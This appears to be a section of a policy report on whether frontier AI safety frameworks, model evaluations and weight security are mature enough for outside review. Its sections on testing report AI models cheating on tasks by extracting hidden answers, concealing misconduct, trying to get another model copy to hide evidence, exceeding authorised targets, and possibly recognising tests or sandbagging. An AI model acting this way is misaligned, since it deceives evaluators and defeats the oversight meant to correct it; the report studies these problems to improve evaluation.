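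Two laws have since incorporated much of the list. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They may go ahead with development, release or use only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. They must also secure the model, use safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, and test with state-of-the-art methods, regardless of how reliable those methods are.

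California's SB 53 is less demanding about content. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, reviews those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, brings in third parties, and protects unreleased weights. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lets the developer decide which capabilities would create that risk, and METR quotes no clause from the law on halting development.

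Apart from requiring incident reports, both laws mostly specify the topics a framework must cover and let developers decide what to say about them. SB 53 may even discourage precision. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Under such a law, a company that writes "we may consider pausing" runs less risk of a fine than one that writes "we will pause". The EU's requirement that tiers be measurable instead encourages precision.

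### One risk, three definitions

Biological weapons should be the easiest case for agreement, because eleven of the twelve companies (all except Cohere) name them or CBRN weapons among the risks they cover. The table shows the lowest threshold that would call for special safeguards at each of three developers. Anthropic's entry comes from the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the other two come from the texts that METR compared.

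| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they can then do | Create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
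| Compared with what | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Evidence | Evaluations and other evidence, argued through in a risk report, with no test specified in advance | Tests that approximate what an adversary could extract, on a version of the model that rarely refuses | Capability tests with added software tools, as part of a wider risk assessment |
| Response | Maintain or improve current protections, including filters, access controls, attack testing and security | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls during development | A safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) approved before external release, and a recommended level of security |

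Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern much the same kind of user, but a model could reach one threshold and not the other. If science graduates using a model could make a known biological agent but had no way to deploy it, the model would reach OpenAI's threshold and might not reach Anthropic's. Whether it reached Google's would depend on an estimate of expected harm, and Google does not define how much harm is "severe".

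The baseline a model is compared with matters just as much. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond other publicly available research and tools. As public tools improve, a new model has to offer more before it crosses Amazon's threshold, whereas OpenAI's baseline stays fixed at 2021. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's, even if both companies ran the same tests and got the same results. xAI instead measures how often its model refuses. It requires the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which doesn't show what the model could do if someone got round the refusals.

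The responses have more in common than the thresholds. All three developers in the table restrict what the model will do for users, secure its weights, and intend to test whether the restrictions hold. None gives a number for how well the restrictions must hold. A reviewer could already ask every developer to state the person, task, baseline and evidence behind a threshold. But ranking companies by how few thresholds they cross would make no sense while the thresholds measure different things.

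### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the same twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational, so the low totals mostly measure how far the companies are from SaferAI's ideal, not how much they differ from one another.

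The "peer ceiling" is more useful for writing criteria. It takes the best score any company achieved on each criterion, which is close to what Wilkinson wanted INPO's benchmarks to be. The ceiling is 54% overall and 75% for governance, but only 39% for risk analysis, where a company has to say how much risk it will accept and why its thresholds keep it within that limit. No company stated a tolerance that combined the probability of a harm with its severity. Criteria based on the best existing practice would therefore be fairly complete for governance but thin for risk analysis.

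The scores also show that a policy can address a topic without setting out clear or detailed commitments. METR found conditions for halting development in eight policies. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 50% for a clear policy to stop when safeguards fall short, and they gave eight of the twelve companies 25% or less. On security, xAI states that it has "appropriate information security standards" sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. METR counted this as a policy on weight security because it checked only whether the company addressed the subject, while SaferAI scored xAI's security measures at 0% because the company gave no detail about them. A review body would have to decide which of these two things its criterion should assess.

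SaferAI's method cannot show whether independent reviewers would agree. One researcher drafted the scores for three of the groups, and another drafted those for governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This is a sensible way to reach a consistent result, but it doesn't produce the two independent sets of scores needed to calculate a kappa. SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so another team could repeat the scoring.

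Small differences in judgement could change the ranking. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, lowering one score from 50% to 25% would take 25/65, or about 0.4 points, off a company's total. Three such changes would erase a one-point lead, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI and between Meta and Google DeepMind. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also rates AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since they scored only the frameworks and others also counted research and reports on individual models. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

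A good score for a written framework does not show that the company follows it. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. SaferAI scored documents but could not watch people at work, which INPO's evaluators do.

Expert opinion gives only limited support for shared criteria. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in 2023 on what AI developers should do, and Stelling and colleagues report that many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that had broad support in that survey. But experts who agree that companies should assess dangerous capabilities may still disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Respondents also had little experience of how safety frameworks worked, because the first one appeared that same year.

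### Anthropic's rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards but recast some of the more demanding future ones as recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, which several developers use.

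Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic will delay a model that could automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

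The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that people had relied on the earlier commitments and that abandoning them made future coordination between developers harder. In a second post, thezvi called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Both sides have a point. Whether a lone pause reduces harm depends on what competitors do, which nobody can know in advance, but a company that drops a commitment under competitive pressure gives the others less reason to make one. A review body covering all the leading developers might help with both problems, because it could check whether competitors were keeping to the same safeguards.

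The change was also less sudden than it looked. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in Anthropic's earlier policy and in OpenAI's that let the company judge its safeguards against those of competitors. Google may accept a level of security that matches what others apply to similar models. Such clauses let the least careful developer lower the standards of the others.

The rewrite left much of the policy unchanged. Anthropic still has an official responsible for implementing it, an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, limits on non-disparagement agreements, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The lower threshold for biological weapons still refers to people with undergraduate science degrees, although it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. The higher threshold has changed more. According to its history of the policy, Anthropic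 (2026) added a threshold about helping state weapons programmes in March 2025 and revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026. The higher threshold now depends on whether a model could stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Major versions came 13 and 16 months apart, so a reviewer who read the policy at any time in 2024 and returned two years later would have found a new one. Some of the most precise requirements worked least well. The first policy required a safety margin large enough for a sixfold increase in a model's scale, but Anthropic later found that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. The policy also required evaluations every three months, which Anthropic changed to six after a year because the deadline encouraged rushed work.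 xAI also retreated from specifics. It put capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after it released a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It is unclear whether the company's safety policy led to this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, cites the Financial Times for the claim that Anthropic had activated part of the policy earlier that month. One case proves little, but a reviewer might learn more from how a company decides to stop than from whether its policy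 promises to do so.

### Verdicts by element

On the evidence of the frameworks alone, no element is settled:

| Element | Verdict | What reviewers could ask for now |
|---|---|---|
| Setting capability thresholds in advance | Provisional | The person, task, baseline and evidence behind each threshold |
| Where the thresholds lie | Contested | The reasons for the choice, and the alternatives considered |
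| Security of weights | Provisional | Which attackers the measures should stop at each level of capability |
| Deployment safeguards | Provisional | A measured result against people trying to defeat them |
| Conditions for halting | Contested | Who can stop a model, on what evidence, and what happened in past cases |
| Accountability | Provisional, and closest to settled | A responsible official, a protected reporting channel and regular outside review |

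Nearly all the leading developers accept the idea of thresholds, but few would recognise one another's version, so the idea and the versions need separate verdicts. Having thresholds also doesn't distinguish strong companies from weak ones. The dispute over halting is about whether it reduces harm at all when only one company does it, and marking Anthropic down for its rewrite would mean taking a side.

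A goal Anthropic set itself shows what a better criterion for deployment safeguards might look like. Anthropic wanted, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October 2026. Anthropic assessed its own result, but an outside reviewer could check such a comparison, and other developers could run one.

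Accountability comes closest to a shared criterion because a reviewer can check it without a theory of how models behave, and because companies differ on it. SaferAI's scores for external audit ranged from 0% to 90%. But the companies have not yet adopted the same arrangements. Only G42 described a dedicated risk committee of managers, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's 2026 policy now makes a similar promise to the external reviewers of its risk reports, who may publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic has to commission such a review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that oversees the company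 asks for one.

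## Are methods for testing models settled enough to benchmark?

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model has reached it. Developers try to find out with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes how developers do this in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the developers' models from outside, describes its own methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The two accounts have much the same steps, and evaluators have to use their judgement at every one.

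### From threat model to decision

To find out whether a new model could help a science graduate make and release a biological weapon, for example, evaluators start with a **threat model**, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. Experts in the field build it from past cases and from what they expect models to be able to do. If they decide that novices fail mostly because they lack laboratory skill, the evaluators will test whether the model can help with laboratory work. A model that helped in another way, such as with planning, could then pass the test and still be dangerous.

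The next step is to choose **a set of tasks**. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use stand-ins. The quickest method is to run the new model on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and compare it with an older model. If the new model scores consistently lower than one the developer already considers safe to release, testing may stop there, after a few days. Otherwise evaluators can test a particular skill that attackers are thought to lack, such as troubleshooting virology experiments, which takes up to a couple of weeks. The most realistic method is to simulate a long stretch of the attack with harmless materials, but the Frontier Model Forum considers such simulations too expensive to repeat for every model.

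**Elicitation** is how evaluators draw out a model's full ability. They try different prompts, give the model software tools and let it reason for longer. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, but attackers may get round the refusals, so developers also test a version that rarely refuses and sometimes train it further on the subject being tested. How far they should go depends on the attacker they have in mind. A novice may have only a well-known trick for getting past refusals, while a well-funded group may be able to remove the safety training altogether.

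Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain test items and then report its score on those items, the score partly reflects the adjusting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of items to explore, 70–80% to tune the set-up, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at during tuning, for the final score.

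**Scoring** is simple for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended ones, a language model often does the marking with a guide written by experts, and people check a sample of its marks. Evaluators also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this comes to about 0.65, so the same model can score 10% or 65% on the same task. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer, and the lower one to an attacker who gets a single chance.

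A score means little without **a human baseline**. Evaluators may compare the model with experts, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. They also decide how much time participants get, what they may look up and how much they are paid for good performance, and each choice can change the result. Small studies also leave much uncertainty. In an invented example, 15 of 50 novices complete a task with the model's help and 10 of 50 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −7 to +27 percentage points. A developer could truthfully report no statistically significant effect, even though the model might have more than doubled the success rate.

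Finally, somebody has to **decide** whether to release the model, weighing the test results against the company's other priorities and formally accepting the remaining risk. Most developers keep the people who run the tests separate from those who build the model, and some also keep the testers separate from whoever makes the release decision. The Forum's report offers no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to need more safeguards. AISI said its long-term ambition was to define in advance which results would put a model over each threshold.

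### What a reviewer could check

A visiting reviewer could check most of this process by asking for the threat model, checking whether the final test questions were used in tuning, reading the records of failed attempts and comparing a sample of automated grades with an expert's. AISI makes such checks easier by writing its methods and a draft of its report before it receives the model. Practice differs even here, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that fixing a plan in advance may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover a test's flaws only when they run it.

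None of these checks would show that the conclusion was right. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability, have been prompted poorly, have refused, or have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), and all four can produce the same score. Unlike INPO's chemistry reviewers at Salem, evaluators have no better method for finding a model's true limit. Before it changed its name in February 2025, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach that limit, and that the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

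Reviewers could learn a little about the quality of a developer's testing after a model's release. Users often find better ways to get work out of a model in the months that follow, and a reviewer could compare their results with the developer's estimates. A developer whose estimates repeatedly turned out too low would be testing badly, even if it kept good records. But the model would already be in use by then, and nobody should wait for an attacker to show how much a model can help with biological weapons.

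### How much the method can change the score

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally reports a "time horizon", the length of the tasks that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

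The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly and may be wrong. Counting cheating as success can credit a model with skill it lacks, because it can find the answer to a long task without the skill the task was meant to measure. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

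METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well have been correct, but most of the evidence for it came from outside METR's own test. A reviewer could confirm that METR had followed its method and disclosed the problem, but would still have to decide whether to trust its judgement.

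A second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. It shows how strongly a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, although the games do not test a dangerous capability. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long task. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so the harness affected the score far more than the amount of reasoning did.

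OpenAI had already argued for using its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that it trains its models with these settings and uses them in its products, so a test without them understates the performance customers get. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, wants a common harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports both results. Journalists did not always distinguish between them. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness.

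The higher figure matters more for safety, because an attacker can use whatever settings the developer sells. A criterion could therefore require developers to test dangerous capabilities with at least the best set-up available to customers. A body comparing developers would also need a common set-up.

"Human level" could also mean quite different things within a single test, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who finished that level, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

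### Faults in the tests themselves

Since August 2024, developers have measured progress with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI audited the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name not given in the problem.

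That is 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the whole set. A model that could not pass any of them would score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. So the slow progress OpenAI had noticed was weak evidence about whether models were still improving.

Some models could pass faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, occasionally word for word. The research group Epoch AI did a separate review, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

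OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public problems as suspect, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public set), while engineers, with five assigned to each problem, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). This gap is a warning for anyone planning peer review, because the two methods gave different results on the same problems.

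The best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. By the lower count of broken problems, only 531 problems, or 72.6%, were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' records. Faults can therefore raise or lower a score, and a developer cannot correct for them with a simple safety margin.

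These were public tests of ordinary programming. A private test of dangerous skills may be better, but fewer people will have checked it for mistakes. OpenAI uses coding results to track progress under its safety framework, so the faults were relevant to safety decisions. Such faults can also shorten the time a criterion stays usable. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and its replacement even sooner, so a criterion naming either would have become outdated within a two-year review cycle.

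### Alignment tests

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it obeys its limits or deceives its operators when it has the chance. They are harder to interpret than capability tests, which measure what a model can do, because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test and may misbehave in use. In a capability test, awareness causes trouble mainly if the model underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum did not yet regard spontaneous sandbagging as a significant risk when it wrote its report, though some developers had begun to check for it.

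Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and that how to measure this is still an open research question. Awareness can also change during training, and in one 2025 experiment it rose from 2% to 20.6%. A single experiment can't establish the rate in other models, but it suggests that a result from early in training may not hold for the finished model.

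METR concentrated on capability when it tested Sol, because it thought limited capability was still the main reason such models could not cause a catastrophic loss of control. It also recorded Sol cheating and concealing misconduct, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported it, so OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

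This reasoning is sound within limits, though it is uncomfortable that both good and bad behaviour count as grounds for concern. Detected misbehaviour can fall because a model behaves better or because it conceals misbehaviour better, and evaluators cannot tell which from the rate alone. METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not normally get before a release. A review body that ranked developers by how rarely their models misbehaved in tests might reward the one whose model was best at recognising tests.

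When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it made a strong alignment claim based on a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It based the test on an incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but OpenAI built both the model and the test, and already knew what kind of failure it wanted to remove. A reviewer would want to know whether Astra also ran without safeguards, whether it recognised the test, and how many times OpenAI ran it. If the runs were independent, no failures in 100 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 with about 0.3%. These estimates would apply only to situations like the test.

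Outside evaluators do not fully solve the trust problem either. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

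### What evaluators agree on

In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the companies in the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that "the metrology of AI safety is still relatively immature" (metrology is the science of measurement). The paper was the first in the Forum's series on evaluation and came before the report on capability assessments. That report drew its examples from models of early 2025, so the statement is at least a year and a half old.

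The advice in that first paper was general. Evaluators should consult experts, test the whole product as well as the model, vary their prompts, and consider how much a model adds to the risk from what people can already find on the web. The later report is much more specific about methods and timing, and other bodies have since gone further.

Much of the progress has been in shared tools. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, in May 2024. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave up its in-house software after a three-month trial of it. In mid-2026 AISI added a guide to the infrastructure around evaluations, covering how to run untrusted code safely, manage access to models and find enough computing power. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* presents the guide as a snapshot of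 current practice. Common software makes results easier to repeat and check, but it doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing, and a flaw in a shared tool may affect every evaluator who uses it.

There is also a fair amount of agreement on procedure. A meeting in December 2025 produced what NIST (2026), the US standards agency, called a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, and the International Network finished its first guidance in July 2026. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start, use separate questions for tuning and final testing, repeat each item, report uncertainty, read transcripts, and keep full logs that include the model version and all settings. Developers could adopt nearly all of these practices immediately.

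However, the guidance covers only existing tests that software can mark. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents, expert-level skill, behavioural tendencies and the help a model gives to people, and it does not discuss how to interpret results. Those omissions include most of what a developer needs to decide whether a model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's members discussed unsolved problems in evaluating agents at the Seoul meeting where they presented the guidance.

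NIST's guidance is at a similar stage. In January 2026 NIST published a first draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, and asked for comments by the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guidance still linked to that draft in July. A companion document, AI 800-3, offers a better way to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which NIST demonstrated on 22 models. In August NIST (2026) sought comments on another draft about evaluation, AI 200-2. Most thresholds for biological weapons depend on how much a model helps people, but NIST's guidance on measuring this reached the draft stage only on 24 November 2026, when its AI centre, CAISSI, asked for comments (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating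 SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Evaluators are also building tests that should be harder to contaminate. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions chosen by experts, which it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes Scale's head of policy on the importance of keeping the data out of models' training. When questions are kept secret, though, outsiders can't look for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some questions and hiding the rest.

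The Forum's description, "relatively immature", is therefore out of date for running automated tests and keeping proper records of them, which evaluators now know quite well how to do. It is still accurate for interpreting scores and measuring alignment, because evaluators are not much closer to agreeing on what a score implies about real-world harm and do not yet have a measurement of alignment that a capable model could not undermine.

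### Verdicts on testing

| Practice | Verdict | What reviewers could ask for now |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Provisional, and close to settled for automated tests | Model version, settings, prompts, number of attempts, full logs, known faults and results under other reasonable scoring rules |
| Elicitation | Provisional | The attacker assumed, the best set-up available to customers, separate tuning and final questions, and how earlier estimates held up after release |
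| Deciding from test results whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Contested | The argument from score to harm, the baseline, the margin for error and who made the decision |
| Alignment claims | Contested | Who built the test, how many runs it had, signs of evaluation awareness and evidence from actual use |

**Documentation** does well on most of the five tests of readiness. Evaluators broadly agree on what to record, and the list should outlast any particular benchmark. The causal argument is simple, because nobody can find a fault in a test without records of it. A documentation criterion would also distinguish between developers, as xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card shows. Evidence that two review teams would reach the same findings is still lacking, but a review body could easily check this by giving both teams the same files. Reporting standards such as STREAM,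 which covers chemical and biological evaluations, offer a starting point for the criterion's wording.

**Elicitation** has a clear purpose and recognisable core methods, but nobody can say in general how much is enough. Reviewers could fairly criticise a developer for testing only a model that refuses dangerous questions, but they would have little basis for criticising one that stopped after three weeks of work instead of six.

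The remaining two practices should not affect a grade yet. A reviewer who marked a developer down for concluding that its model was below a threshold would usually be replacing one expert's judgement with another's. Alignment claims are also hard to grade because a model that scores better might actually be worse.

A criterion limited to documentation would still do some good. METR's report on Sol would meet it, because METR published all three estimates and explained why it trusted none of them. A developer that published only the 11.3-hour estimate would have followed METR's usual scoring rule but made the same data look much more certain. A reviewer with access to the logs could report the omission as a finding.

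## Is security settled enough to benchmark?

Security at a frontier AI developer involves two jobs. One is to keep outsiders and dishonest employees from stealing a model's weights. Anyone who gets a copy can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The other is containment, or keeping AI agents inside the environment where they have permission to work. Both depend on access controls, firewalls and logs, but the industry knows much more about preventing theft than about containment.

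### Why only weight security has certified auditors

Model weights are files, and companies have been protecting valuable files for decades. ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, dates from 2005 and has had two major revisions. To get certified, a company hires an auditor, usually from a firm that a national accreditation body has approved, who returns every year. American customers more often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on a company's controls and, in the stricter version, on whether they worked over several months. NIST maintains a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which it wrote for US government systems. An AI review body could borrow criteria from all three and hire people who already know how to apply them.

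The certificates are of limited use to a reviewer. Under ISO 27001, a company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and assesses its own risks. The auditor checks that the company manages those risks. A certificate for a chatbot service may not cover the research computers that hold an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates for their commercial services, so holding one does little to distinguish strong developers from weak ones.

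No established certificate exists for containing an AI agent. Developers run agents in sandboxes, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines as isolated environments for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Security researchers have long used sandboxes to study malicious software, but an AI agent, unlike an ordinary computer virus, can look for flaws in its sandbox and write new tools to exploit them. Most security controls are also designed to stop intruders who start outside, whereas an agent starts inside with permission to run code. The developer has to limit what the agent can reach without making it useless.

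Expertise in preventing weight theft does not guarantee competence at isolating test environments. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the security firm's chief executive helped write the best-known study of weight theft. Irregular also ran tests of OpenAI's models in 2026, and OpenAI reported that a configuration mistake had left one supposedly isolated test environment connected to the internet.

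### RAND's five levels

That study, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024, gave developers a common vocabulary for weight security. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
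| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mainly state agencies |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

The levels describe outcomes, most of which a reviewer cannot observe. A reviewer cannot arrange for a hostile state to attack a developer as a test, and a record with no known thefts is weak evidence because a careful thief would copy the weights without the developer noticing. The RAND study partly solves this problem by dividing theft into 38 kinds of attack and estimating which attackers could carry out each one. A reviewer could list all the attacks within reach of a crime syndicate, identify which control blocks each one, and test those controls.

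Most later work has been on the highest level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's catalogue to AI data centres. It has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to plan those years ahead. More than 50 people, including decision-makers from AI companies, are taking part in the project, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants companies to be able to reach this level within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to operate at it straight away.

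The SL5 standard is only at version 0.1, and some of it may not be feasible yet. According to its chapter on *Security architecture*, current AI chips fall short of the requirements, partly because their makers do not design them to resist physical attack. The *Open questions* include whether suitable chips will arrive in time and whether a developer could still train one model across several sites, since the standard may require staff to carry large transfers between sites on physical media. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, has called for a national effort to solve such problems (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A reviewer could ask a developer about its plans for SL5 but could not fairly mark it down for lacking chips that are not yet on sale.

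The lower levels are closer to a usable standard, though several groups are writing one. At NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026), a single afternoon session included talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from NIST's own AI centre, then called CAISI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published four days later, covers the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in existing protections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven baseline such as NIST's and adding what AI needs. It warns that monitoring designed for office networks may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates any decision to shut down part of the cluster.

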